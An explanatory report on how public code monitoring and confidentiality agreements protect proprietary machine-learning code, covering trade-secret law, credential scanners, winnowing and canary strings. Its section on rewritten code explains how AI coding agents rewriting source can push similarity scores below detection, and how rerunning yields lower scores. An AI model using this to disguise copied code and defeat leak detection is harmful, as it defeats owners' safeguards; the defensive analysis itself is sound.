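# How far public monitoring and confidentiality agreements protect proprietary machine-learning code

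## Machine-learning code as a trade secret and the two safeguards

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The companies that build the largest machine-learning systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, spend heavily on chips and data, but a good part of their lead over competitors consists of programs, settings files and notes on which experiments worked. Anyone with access can copy this text in seconds, so the companies try to keep it private.

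Two common safeguards are public monitoring and confidentiality agreements. Public monitoring means searching public code repositories and similar places for a company's code or its credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that open its systems). A repository is a folder of code together with its history, and GitHub, the best-known host, lets anyone read repositories that their owners make public. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, is a contract that forbids the signer from disclosing or misusing specified information. How well either safeguard works depends on what leaks and how.

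### What the companies keep private

Training code is the programs and settings used to prepare data, train a model and adjust it afterwards. The settings are mostly numbers, such as how much the model is corrected at each step or how much of each kind of text goes into the data. Experiment logs record which settings a team tried and the results, so a competitor who read them could avoid repeating the team's failures. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems, whether it is in code, in a document or in someone's memory.

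Model weights, training code and algorithmic insights differ enormously in size. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. An algorithmic insight often takes a few sentences to state, perhaps only one. Training code falls in between. A complete custom pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Fifty thousand lines of forty characters each make two megabytes, less than a millionth of a three-terabyte weights file. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the code takes a small fraction of a second to send, while the weights take nearly seven hours,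 which gives security staff a chance to notice the transfer.

Access to model weights also differs from access to training code. A company can keep the weights file on a few servers and off laptops, because many people can use the model every day through an internal service without touching the file. But engineers need to read, change and run training code, so copies end up on their own machines.

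| Material | Rough size | Who needs it | How one person could take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, with its settings | Up to tens of thousands of lines; a few megabytes | Most engineers on the project | Copy it to a laptop, a memory stick or a personal account |
| Experiment logs | From a page of results to large files of measurements | Researchers and their managers | Download them, photograph a screen, or remember the main results |
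| Model weights | Several terabytes | Few people need the file itself | A long transfer, or a physical drive |
| Algorithmic insight | From one sentence to a whole engineering system | Anything from a few researchers to several teams | Remember it |

Trade secrets also differ in their value to a thief. Anyone with enough hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a competitor that has them can apply the method to every model it builds from then on.

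The categories overlap in practice. A single training recipe may exist in a script, in internal documentation and in its developers' memory, in which case restricting access to the script protects only one copy.

### Three routes to exposure

The first way code leaks is accidental publication. An engineer sets a repository to public when it should be private, or a release includes a debugging file from which a reader can reconstruct the original code. The law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* attributes many leaks to mistakes in ordinary collaboration, such as a wrong setting, a contractor's error, or a cloud folder shared with too many people. This claim is based on lawyers' experience, not a count of leaks, but it is consistent with how much code people share in a working day.

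Insider copying is the deliberate copying of code by an employee, contractor or supplier with authorised access. The copy usually goes somewhere private, such as a personal cloud account, a drive or a new employer's system. A search of public repositories will not find it there, though the company's logs may show the transfer.

Researchers can also take knowledge with them in their heads when they change jobs, which they do often. Toner told the Senate committee that they frequently carry algorithmic insights from one company or country to another in this way. This involves no file transfer and leaves nothing unusual in the logs.

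Outsiders also break into companies. Neither safeguard helps much against these break-ins, except when the outsider gets in with a credential that an engineer published by mistake.

In distillation, a competitor sends a model a large number of questions through ordinary customer access and trains its own model on the answers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that this requires no stolen weights or breached server. It requires no leaked code either, so neither public monitoring nor a confidentiality agreement with staff detects it.

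### Why companies rely on secrecy

Patents and copyright protect software to some extent but fit training methods badly. A patent gives its owner an exclusive right for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. Competitors could then read how the training method works, and the owner would have trouble finding out if one of them used it inside its own data centre. Some techniques also give an advantage over competitors for only weeks, far less time than a patent application takes.

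Copyright covers the way a program is written but not the method it uses, so a competitor who learns how a training script works and writes a new one from scratch has copied no protected expression. Under US case law, material that an AI system generates entirely by itself also generally has no copyright, although Venable adds that a person's selection, arrangement or editing of the output may still qualify. Companies whose engineers write code with AI assistance may therefore hold copyright in less of it than they assumed.

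Trade-secret law protects much of what other laws leave unprotected. It covers methods as well as text, requires no registration and has no fixed end date. According to the lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies have turned to trade-secret lawsuits because other protection is scarce and competition for engineers is fierce. However, the protection lasts only as long as the secrecy does, and it doesn't apply against a competitor who finds the same thing independently.

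### The legal definition, element by element

In the United States the federal definition stands in section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. Congress wrote the first version in 1996. In 2016 it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gave owners a right to sue for misappropriation in federal court; the Senate vote was 87 to 0, as the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2016) records. State laws have a similar structure. Under the federal definition an owner has to show the following:

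- The information is of a covered kind. The list is long and includes methods, techniques, processes, "programs, or codes", in tangible or intangible form. A training script qualifies, and so can an insight that nobody ever wrote down.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people do not generally know it.
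- Those other people could not readily work it out by proper means.

The "other people" are those who could profit from the information. Until 2016 the text referred to "the public", and the change matters for a specialised field. Most of the public has never heard of a learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the corrections made to a model as training goes on), but a schedule that every competing laboratory already uses is not a trade secret.

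Both safeguards are meant to keep code from spreading, but they also serve as evidence for the reasonable-measures requirement. A company can show a judge that it has its engineers sign agreements, limits who can open the code and looks for leaks. The statute doesn't list specific measures, but a company can clearly fail the requirement by letting anyone in the building open its code.

### What counts as misappropriation

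Owning a trade secret gives the owner a claim only against those who misappropriate it, which means acquiring, disclosing or using it in one of the ways that section 1839 sets out.

Acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. They do not include reverse engineering (working out from a product how its makers built it) or independent derivation.

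Disclosing or using a trade secret without consent is misappropriation if the person knew, or had reason to know, that they learned it under circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret. This is the provision that applies to employees, and a signed confidentiality agreement is the simplest proof of the duty. The provision's wording does not require that the person intended to publish the code, so a careless upload could be misappropriation as well as a malicious one. A new employer is also liable if it uses the code and has reason to know that it came from someone who owed such a duty.

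A further provision covers strangers who learn a secret "by accident or mistake". Suppose a programmer at another company downloads a script from a public repository in good faith, which is not improper. If she then learns that the script is a trade secret and reached her by accident, and she has not yet materially changed her position (by building a product on it, say), any later use or disclosure can count as misappropriation. These provisions apply only while the script remains a trade secret. Once enough people have it that competitors generally know its contents, it no longer meets the definition.

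An owner who wins can get a court order against further use, and money for its loss and for the other side's unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages. The order cannot stop a person from taking a new job. It can put conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just because of what the person knows. This seriously limits the owner's protection when someone leaves with the knowledge in their head. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, and theft intended to benefit a foreign power is a separate offence (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2024).

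The owner must also sue within three years of the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If a company never looks for leaks, that period may start before it learns of the misappropriation.

### What a confidentiality agreement contains

Wording varies between companies, but much the same clauses recur.

The agreement first defines what information it covers. The definition might include all non-public technical and business information, but a more careful one names source code, model designs, datasets and experiment results. AI companies usually add an assignment of inventions, which gives the employer ownership of whatever the employee creates at work. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise employers to define confidential information and trade secrets clearly and to state which obligations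 continue after the employee leaves. A vague definition makes it hard for an engineer to know whether a particular script is covered, and for the employer to prove later that it was.

The agreement then says that the signer may use the information only for the job or project and must protect it. In a contract that Anthropic uses with outside organisations, the recipient must take at least reasonable care of the information and is responsible for the acts of its own representatives.

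A return-of-material clause requires the signer to give back or destroy every copy when the work ends or the owner asks. Employers often tie this clause to an exit procedure in which they recover devices, check security logs and have the departing employee swear that they have taken nothing. The sworn statement does not reveal hidden copies, but it makes it harder for the employee to claim later that keeping them was an oversight.

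Confidentiality agreements usually set different durations for different kinds of information. Ordinary business information may stay confidential for a fixed number of years, while the duty to protect trade secrets commonly lasts as long as they remain secret. If a single fixed term covered everything, the owner would lose contractual protection when it expired, even for code that was still valuable.

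The Anthropic contract does not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, that the recipient gets from a third party who was free to share it, or that the recipient develops independently. The first exception applies only if the recipient is not at fault, so an engineer who accidentally publishes a script cannot defend herself by pointing out that it is now public. The contract also allows disclosure that a law or court requires, normally with prompt notice to the owner. US law protects an employee who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a lawyer, regardless of the agreement's terms.

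Contractors often sign additional terms. Venable recommends a right to audit the contractor, a duty to report incidents promptly and help resolve them, and a ban on reusing the client's code or data for other purposes.

A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who signed it, so the owner has to rely on trade-secret law or copyright against anyone else who downloads the script.

### Prevent, detect, contain, remedy

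To protect its code, a company first tries to prevent a leak. If that fails, it has to detect the leak, contain its spread, and seek a remedy for any remaining harm.

Public monitoring belongs to the detection step. It works by credential scanning, which is an automatic search for strings that look like credentials, and by code matching, which compares public code with private code to find copies or near copies. Both begin only after publication. (Similar software can check code before it leaves the company, and is then a form of prevention, but at that point it is no longer searching public places.)

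Before a leak, a confidentiality agreement sets out what people may not do and gives them a reason to be careful. Afterwards, it supports a claim in court. Between the leak and any court claim, it contributes little except a duty to cooperate. It never physically prevents anyone from uploading a file.

An engineer who wants to finish a job at home might upload a folder, along with its history of changes, to her personal GitHub account and leave the repository public. The folder might contain an 800-line training script that mixes four kinds of data in proportions the company found after months of trials. One line of the script might also contain a credential for the company's cloud storage.

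The engineer signed a confidentiality agreement on her first day, but it did not prevent the upload because she did not realize that moving her own work to her own account was a disclosure. A tool that blocked the upload or a rule that kept the script off her laptop would have stopped her.

If the script contains a credential, a scanner has a fair chance of spotting it, because many credentials have a recognisable format. Otherwise, the company would need to have set up code matching for this particular code in advance. Until somebody notices the script, strangers can download it, and the company has no record of who they are.

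To contain the leak, the company first cancels the credential, which makes every copy of it useless. It cannot revoke the data proportions in the same way. The engineer can delete the repository, and her agreement probably obliges her to help, but deleting only the file would leave it readable in the repository's history. Another user may also have made a fork, a copy under a different account that can remain after the original is deleted. For forks, the company can send GitHub a takedown notice, a copyright demand to remove the material that lists the exact addresses and files. Hosts act more readily on copyright claims than on claims of confidentiality alone, but the copyright may offer little protection if an AI system wrote most of the script. A notice cannot remove copies from strangers' own computers.

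The company has a contract claim against the engineer, but she probably can't pay for months of lost research. It may also have a trade-secret claim against a competitor who used the script knowing where it came from, unless the script had already spread too widely to still be secret. For this reason, Venable warns clients not to confuse a takedown with recovery. If the account that posted the code were anonymous, the company would first have to go to court to identify its owner, as Twitter did in 2023 when some of its source code appeared on GitHub.

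Suppose the engineer copies the same script to a private drive because she is about to join a competitor. Public monitoring would not detect this copy, so the company depends on its own logs and on inspecting her devices. The agreement becomes more useful because it helps show that she knew the script was not hers to take.

Even if she copies nothing and only remembers the four proportions, the agreement forbids her to use them in the new job. To enforce it, her old employer would have to show that the competitor got its numbers from her memory and not from its own trials.

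## How leak detectors work and how they perform in tests

A scanner can spot a credential it has never seen before by the credential's format. A company's training script looks much like anyone else's, so a detector can recognise it only by comparing it with the private original or by finding something the company planted in it.

### Credential scanning step by step

Most scanners start by looking for known patterns. Many services begin their credentials with a fixed prefix, such as `sk-` for OpenAI, `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud and `ghp_` for GitHub. The scanner's developers write each format as a regular expression, which specifies the characters allowed at each position, and the scanner checks every line against it. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the expression for the payments company Stripe: `sk` or `pk`,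 then `test` or `live`, then 10 to 32 letters and digits. This also matches a dummy key with only ones after the prefix. Such patterns are little use for finding passwords, because people can choose any characters they like.

Some credentials have no prefix but look random, so scanners also measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. A string of identical letters scores 0, and a string of sixteen different characters scores 4. The measure is crude, as Basak and colleagues show by comparing a jumble of 47 letters and digits with the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString". Both score about 4.1, so no cut-off can separate them. Scanners that rely on entropy also flag the long, random-looking but harmless identifiers that the version-control program Git gives to every saved change.

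A classifier trained on labelled examples can remove some of these false alarms by using the text around a candidate string, often 200 characters of it. A nearby phrase such as "replace with your key" suggests a placeholder, while a call to a live payment service suggests a real key.

Finally, some scanners, such as the widely used open-source tool TruffleHog, can check whether the credential still works by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the credential, the alert is genuine and urgent. If the service rejects it, it may still be a real credential that the owner has already cancelled. A scanner outside a company's network can't check a password for the company's internal database.

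In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents, for credential leaks. Keyword searches and code analysis left 3,156 candidates. Running those in an isolated test environment left 1,427, and human reviewers confirmed 520.

### How well credential scanners do in tests

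A leak detector's precision is the share of its alerts that are right, and its recall is the share of real leaks that it finds. Making a detector alert less readily can raise its precision at the expense of recall, and making it alert more readily can do the opposite.

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public repositories. Its makers used 761 patterns to extract 97,479 candidate strings, then labelled each by hand, identifying 15,084 real credentials. The tools have changed a good deal since 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much precision and recall can differ.

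| Scanner (2023 version) | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" (vendor unnamed) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% |

Recall here counts a credential as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository. Recall for GitHub's scanner drops to 3% if it has to report every place where the credential occurs, which matters to an owner trying to delete every copy. The scanners missed credentials because their patterns were faulty or missing, or because they skipped some file types. One scanner ignored web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the five file types with the most credentials.

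SecretBench includes only credentials that matched at least one of its 761 patterns, so the detectors' real recall was probably lower than the table suggests. Nobody knows how many other credentials the repositories contained.

Small changes in the text next to a credential can also affect whether a scanner detects it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated artificial credentials from the scanners' rules and placed them in different surroundings. Mishra's own scanner found over 99% of them in ten kinds of surroundings and 52% in an unfavourable one. Gitleaks had an unrelated fault that made it miss most credential types in some positions. TruffleHog had neither problem but recognised the fewest types. Mishra declines to rank the three on recall, because they shared only ten credential types and no difference was statistically significant.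 Their ranking on false alarms reversed between artificial files and 292,527 lines of real code.

The language-model detectors of 2025 and 2026 have much better reported scores. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), Rahman, Wahab and colleagues used the 761 patterns to find candidate secrets and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify them. After further training on labelled examples, the model made 4 false alarms and 37 misses on 3,000 test strings, for a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 97.5%.

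There are two reasons to discount this result. Half of the test strings were real credentials, whereas in ordinary code hardly any strings are. The strings also came from SecretBench, where 69% of samples have the same surrounding text as another sample, according to *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026). A model can therefore be tested on text it memorised in training. When Soltaniani and Ghafari tested only on unique samples, the recall of a random forest, a simple classifier, fell from 86% to 56%, while that of GraphCodeBERT, a larger model trained on code, fell only from 98% to 92%. They did not retest the Llama detector, but Rahman and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates when they describe how they prepared the data, so their score is probably a little too high.

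Another benchmark, CredData, also has gaps. Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, used it to test a detector built on the older models BERT and GPT-2. They report a 13% gain in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, over earlier work. Their categories omit some credentials that administrators use to run servers and networks, and any type not yet documented. OpenAI (2026), in the model card for its Privacy Filter, also describes a test on CredData. The test uses only the labels for confirmed credentials and discards those for false and uncertain cases, so it gives no separate result for the strings that human labellers found hardest.

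General-purpose models can also raise false alarms. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), open models that scanned whole projects often flagged code that loads credentials from a separate private file. Developers use such files to keep credentials out of the code.

*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that warns people before they post a credential in a GitHub bug report. The tool's precision was 92% on the paper's own benchmark. On reports from 178 real projects, the same model had a recall of 87% for credentials but a precision of only 51%, so about half its warnings were wrong. Pattern matching alone had a precision of 6.8% on the benchmark. Its recall there was perfect, but only because the test strings had been selected with the same patterns.

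### Comparing public code with private code

Detecting a leaked training script that contains no credentials requires code matching, and the simplest method compares exact hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. Identical files always get the same number, and different files almost never do. A company can hash its private files once, hash public files as they appear and look for equal numbers. This takes little computation, and the few false alarms mostly come from open-source files that the company also uses. However, the method misses edited copies, because adding even one space changes the hash completely.

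Token fingerprints survive small edits. A token is the smallest meaningful piece of a program, such as a keyword, a name or a bracket. The standard algorithm is winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, published in 2003 and used in MOSS, a plagiarism checker for programming courses. For code it works as follows:

1. Remove comments and spacing, and replace every variable name with the same placeholder.
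2. Hash every run of k consecutive tokens.
3. Slide a window over the hashes, w at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie).
4. Look up the kept hashes, called fingerprints, in an index of the private code.

Schleimer and colleagues give an example with letters in place of tokens, where k is 5 and w is 4. The text produces 17 hashes, starting 77, 74, 42, 17, 98. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the algorithm keeps the smallest, 17. The next window holds 74, 42, 17 and 98, and its smallest hash is the same 17, so the algorithm doesn't record it again. Neighbouring windows usually share their smallest hash, so the algorithm keeps only five of the 17 hashes as fingerprints.

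The algorithm is guaranteed to catch any shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens. A run of that length contains w overlapping runs of k tokens, so the two programs have one whole window of hashes in common. The algorithm keeps the smallest hash in each window, so it keeps the same hash from both programs. Simpler schemes, such as keeping every tenth hash, lack this guarantee. One extra token at the top of a file would shift all the positions, and the copy would share no fingerprints with the original.

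A larger window makes the index smaller but lengthens the shortest match that the algorithm is sure to catch. On random data, the algorithm keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, where w is the window size, so a window of 100 keeps about 2%. Users can fingerprint standard text, such as licence notices, and tell the program to ignore matches with it. A company searching for its training code would need to do this with the many lines it copied from public tutorials.

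### What renaming and rewriting do

A basic training loop in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, might look like this:

```python
for batch in loader:
    loss = model(batch)
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
    opt.zero_grad()
```

For each batch of examples, the program measures the model's error, calculates how each weight contributed to it, corrects the weights, and clears those calculations before the next batch.

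Suppose someone renames `batch` to `b`, `loader` to `data`, `loss` to `err`, `model` to `net` and `opt` to `optim`. The file's exact hash changes. After the placeholder V replaces the variable names, though, both versions become the same 26 tokens:

`for V in V : V = V ( V ) V . backward ( ) V . step ( ) V . zero_grad ( )`

Winnowing therefore produces identical fingerprints. Now suppose the person restructures the loop as well:

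```python
def update(b):
    optim.zero_grad()
    net(b).backward()
    return optim.step()

for b in data:
    update(b)
```

This trains the model in the same way, but the longest run of tokens it shares with the original is now the six-token `for V in V : V`. With k = 5 and w = 4, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect only shared runs of at least eight tokens. It might still keep a matching hash by chance, but a match on six tokens this common would be worthless as evidence.

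Some detectors compare what programs do, so that they can find copies whose code has been restructured. One method uses a model to convert each piece of code into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for programs that have similar functions. Another uses a language model to judge whether two programs do the same thing, and a third runs both programs and compares their outputs. Any of these methods might match a restructured training loop to the original, but they would also match it to thousands of unrelated training loops, because nearly all training works the same way.

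| Method | Renamed loop | Restructured loop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No match | No match |
| Winnowing | Full match | No guaranteed match |
| Comparison by meaning | Match, along with many unrelated loops | Possible match, along with many unrelated loops |

The valuable part of a training script may also be very small. In the earlier example of an engineer who uploads her work, it was four numbers giving the proportions of the training data. If someone copied those numbers into an entirely different program, only a search for the numbers themselves would find them.

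### Planted markers

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by putting a canary string in a private file, perhaps in a comment. A canary string is a long random string that appears nowhere else. If it turns up in a public repository, the file almost certainly came from the company. Thirty-two random hexadecimal characters have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a chance match is practically impossible even among billions of files. If each team's copy contains a different string, the company also learns which copy leaked. A canary in a comment is lost if a person deletes the comments or an AI system rewrites the file without them.

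A decoy credential looks like a real key but opens nothing. When somebody tries it, a system alerts the company and records the time and network address. The decoy can therefore reveal a private copy that a search of public repositories would miss. But it works only if someone is curious or greedy enough to try the key. An engineer who takes a script to a competitor already knows what it does and has little reason to use its credentials.

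Chen and colleagues used a related technique when they ran the agent skills, supplying mock credentials and recording where each skill sent them. They could watch every connection because they controlled the machine, but a company with a decoy on a stranger's computer sees nothing until the stranger uses the decoy.

### Tests of code matching on rewritten code

Most tests of code matching come from teaching, where students copy homework and disguise it. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) made over four million comparisons of student programs with JPlag, a checker that measures how much of two programs is made up of matching runs of tokens. Renaming variables doesn't affect such a checker, but adding useless statements does, because it breaks long matching runs into short ones.

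Sağlam and Schmid tested two defences, one that removes useless statements and restores the order of the rest, and one that joins neighbouring matches. The defences widened the gap between copied and unrelated programs by up to 99.65 percentage points when statements had been added, but by at most 19 points when AI had rewritten the code. Detecting copied homework is also much easier than public monitoring, because the teacher has a closed set of submissions that all answer the same assignment.

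In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the complete source of six Python projects and asked for rewrites. The agents produced 69 rewrites without human editing, and the researchers used JPlag to compare each one with its original.

The instructions in the prompt had a large effect on similarity scores. On one project, when the prompt specified new names and new lines but the same file layout, the median similarity was 64%, high enough to reveal the copying. For the main test, the prompt specified a new architecture from the ground up, and 42 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25%. Rewrites of different projects scored as much as 10.5% against each other. Against their own originals, 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that, so JPlag's scores didn't distinguish them from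 unrelated code. The rewriting took a median of 30 minutes and the repairs another 20, after which 46 of the 54 passed the researchers' tests of behaviour.

The scores also varied a lot between identical runs. When one agent was given the same project and prompt three times, the similarity scores were 48%, 2% and 39%, so anyone who wants a low score can run the agent again.

This has already mattered in a public dispute. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, released an AI-written version under a more permissive licence. The original author objected, and the maintainer answered that JPlag found at most 1.29% similarity. According to Moumoula and colleagues' results, a score that low is equally consistent with an independent program and a rewrite made with the original at hand. People have also used AI to rewrite leaked commercial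 code, including that of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

Moumoula and colleagues looked for other traces. The rewrites kept on average 54% of the original's outside libraries and 48% of its distinctive strings, numbers and settings, compared with 10% and 13% for unrelated projects. But programs that a researcher wrote separately for the same tasks shared about as much with the originals as the rewrites did, so this overlap is not good evidence of copying. A face-swapping program, for example, needs certain image libraries whoever writes it. Most of a training script would presumably also resemble one written independently, except for any unusual private setting that no outsider would choose.

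The comparison programs are the weak point of this study. There was only one per project, and the same person wrote them all after reading the originals. The projects were also small (under 10,000 lines each), and the agents were not leading models when the paper appeared. Above all, the researchers already knew which original to compare with which rewrite, while a company that monitors public code has to find the pair first.

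Evidence on comparing code by meaning is more limited. Moumoula and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-3.5 found 7% of the pairs of functions that do the same thing but are structured differently, and GPT-4 found 23%. Both models are long outdated, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Why rare leaks produce mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector does badly when what it looks for is rare. GitHub users made about 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) in a recent year. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of them contained a particular firm's code, and that the firm's detector has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

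The detector finds 900 of the 1,000. It also flags 0.01% of the remaining commits, or about 194,000. One alert in 217 is right, a precision of 0.46%. At a minute per alert, checking them all would take more than 3,200 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

If b is the share of commits that contain the code, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, better recall barely raises precision. Finding all 1,000 leaks would raise it from 0.46% to 0.51%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 4.4%.

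These tests are also too small to confirm the assumed false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The 2025 detector of Rahman and colleagues raised 4 false alarms on 1,500 harmless strings, or 0.27%. A pattern had already picked out those strings, so the rate on ordinary code should be lower, but 1,500 strings are too few to show that it is as low as 0.01%. The code-matching test is too small as well. Moumoula and colleagues compared 1,215 pairs of rewrites from different projects and none scored above 10.5%, so an alarm set at 25% would have raised no false alarms. A true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, twenty times the assumed one, could easily have produced the same result.

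A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has 95% recall and wrongly passes 1% of the false alarms. The firm would then have 855 true alerts and about 1,940 false ones, which a small team could work through. The firm can check a credential by testing whether it still works, and might check code by looking for a canary string or a long run of matching tokens.

The firm can also narrow its search, for example to accounts that belong to its staff and contractors and commits that mention its internal project names. Suppose this leaves two million commits, which include 600 of the 1,000 leaks. The same detector now gives 540 true alerts and about 200 false ones, a precision of 73%, but it finds 540 leaks instead of 900. Even a perfect detector would miss the other 400 leaks, such as those from an anonymous account that uses none of the project names, because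 they are outside the search.

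## What scans of public repositories have found

Researchers and security companies have searched public code on a large scale since the late 2010s. They have looked mostly for credentials, because finding leaked proprietary code by matching requires the private original, which outsiders don't have. The results are also relevant to proprietary code, because a leaked credential may give access to the server where a company keeps its code or model weights, and because the same habits probably lead people to leak both credentials and code.

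### Counting leaked credentials

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) ran the first large study, *How Bad Can It Git?*. They queried GitHub's search service for nearly six months from October 2017 and searched a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. They looked only for private cryptographic keys and for credentials with distinctive formats from 11 platforms, and found 201,642 unique keys and credentials in more than 100,000 repositories. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 89% were sensitive, meaning that the owner had published them by mistake and they posed a real risk.

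GitGuardian, a company that sells credential scanning, now monitors public GitHub commits continuously. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) lists 28.65 million new credentials in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of credentials per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian partly credits a GitHub feature that blocks some common credentials before they become public.

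These totals depend heavily on who is counting. GitGuardian first put the 2024 total at 23.8 million, then cut it to about 21 million after running an improved filter over its old data. GitHub counted 39 million for the same year in *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* (2025). *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) calls GitGuardian's number "a vendor measurement, not a census", since it depends on what the company counts as a credential and how it treats duplicates. GitGuardian's trend over time is more trustworthy than its yearly totals, because the company applied the same filter to every year since 2021.

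About 1.28 million of the 2025 credentials were for AI services, up 81%. They include 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose service was so new that protective filters did not yet cover it. GitGuardian also counted more than 130,000 keys for Hugging Face, a site where companies store public and private models. Leaks of keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, roughly doubled. Hugging Face and Weights & Biases keys can give access to model weights and experiment logs, but nobody has determined how many belong to companies with anything worth stealing. More than half of the people active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, so beginners must have leaked many of the keys.

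### The Forbes AI 50

For its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic. It left out the few with no presence on GitHub. Its researchers assumed that GitHub's scanner, the companies' own tools and rival vendors had already covered the official repositories, so they concentrated on places that ordinary scans miss.

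They searched the full history of each repository and its forks, including deleted forks. They also searched workflow logs (the text that automated builds and tests print as they run) and gists (short snippets that GitHub users post separately from their repositories). To find people connected with each company, they started from its public list of members, then added followers, contributors, accounts with the company's name in their profile, and matching accounts on Hugging Face and on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages. After confirming who was connected with the company, they scanned those people's personal repositories. They also added patterns for AI services that standard scanners often lack.

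Wiz verified at least one leaked credential at 65% of the companies scanned, or roughly 30 firms. One of these firms had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so a scan of its official repositories would have had nothing to search. A company with 60 public repositories and 28 members had no leak that Wiz could find.

In the worst case, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company that Wiz does not name. Employees of the same company had leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys that could be used to manage its account on its own monitoring platform. ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, had left a key in a settings file used to connect AI models to outside tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 credentials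 in files of that type across public GitHub, and says that putting them there is a practice recommended in popular setup guides.

Because Wiz verified the credentials, false alarms are unlikely to have inflated the 65%. The figure is much weaker evidence of how serious the leaks were, because a company counts once whether it leaked a minor key in one employee's hobby project or a token for its whole collection of models. Wiz gives examples of serious leaks but doesn't count them. Wiz also sells security scanning, and its researchers began with the hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough GitHub footprint had leaked something. The two companies described above suggest that the size of a company's footprint is a poor predictor of whether it has leaked anything.

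Contractors can also leak credentials, and a company that monitors only its own staff would miss these leaks. GitGuardian found 1,834 critical or highly sensitive credentials leaked by developers associated with 13 consulting firms, and notes that such leaks often come from personal accounts.

### From a rate per commit to the risk for a team

GitGuardian also reports a leak rate per commit of 1.5% across public GitHub in 2025 and 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code. If each commit leaks a credential with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n commits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 commits, that chance is 78% at the 1.5% rate and 96% at the 3.2% rate.

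GitGuardian reports that 1.5% of commits contain a credential, but this is probably too high. Dividing 28.65 million credentials by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%, so the figure appears to be the number of credentials per commit. A commit with ten credentials would then count ten times, and the share of commits with at least one would be lower than 1.5%.

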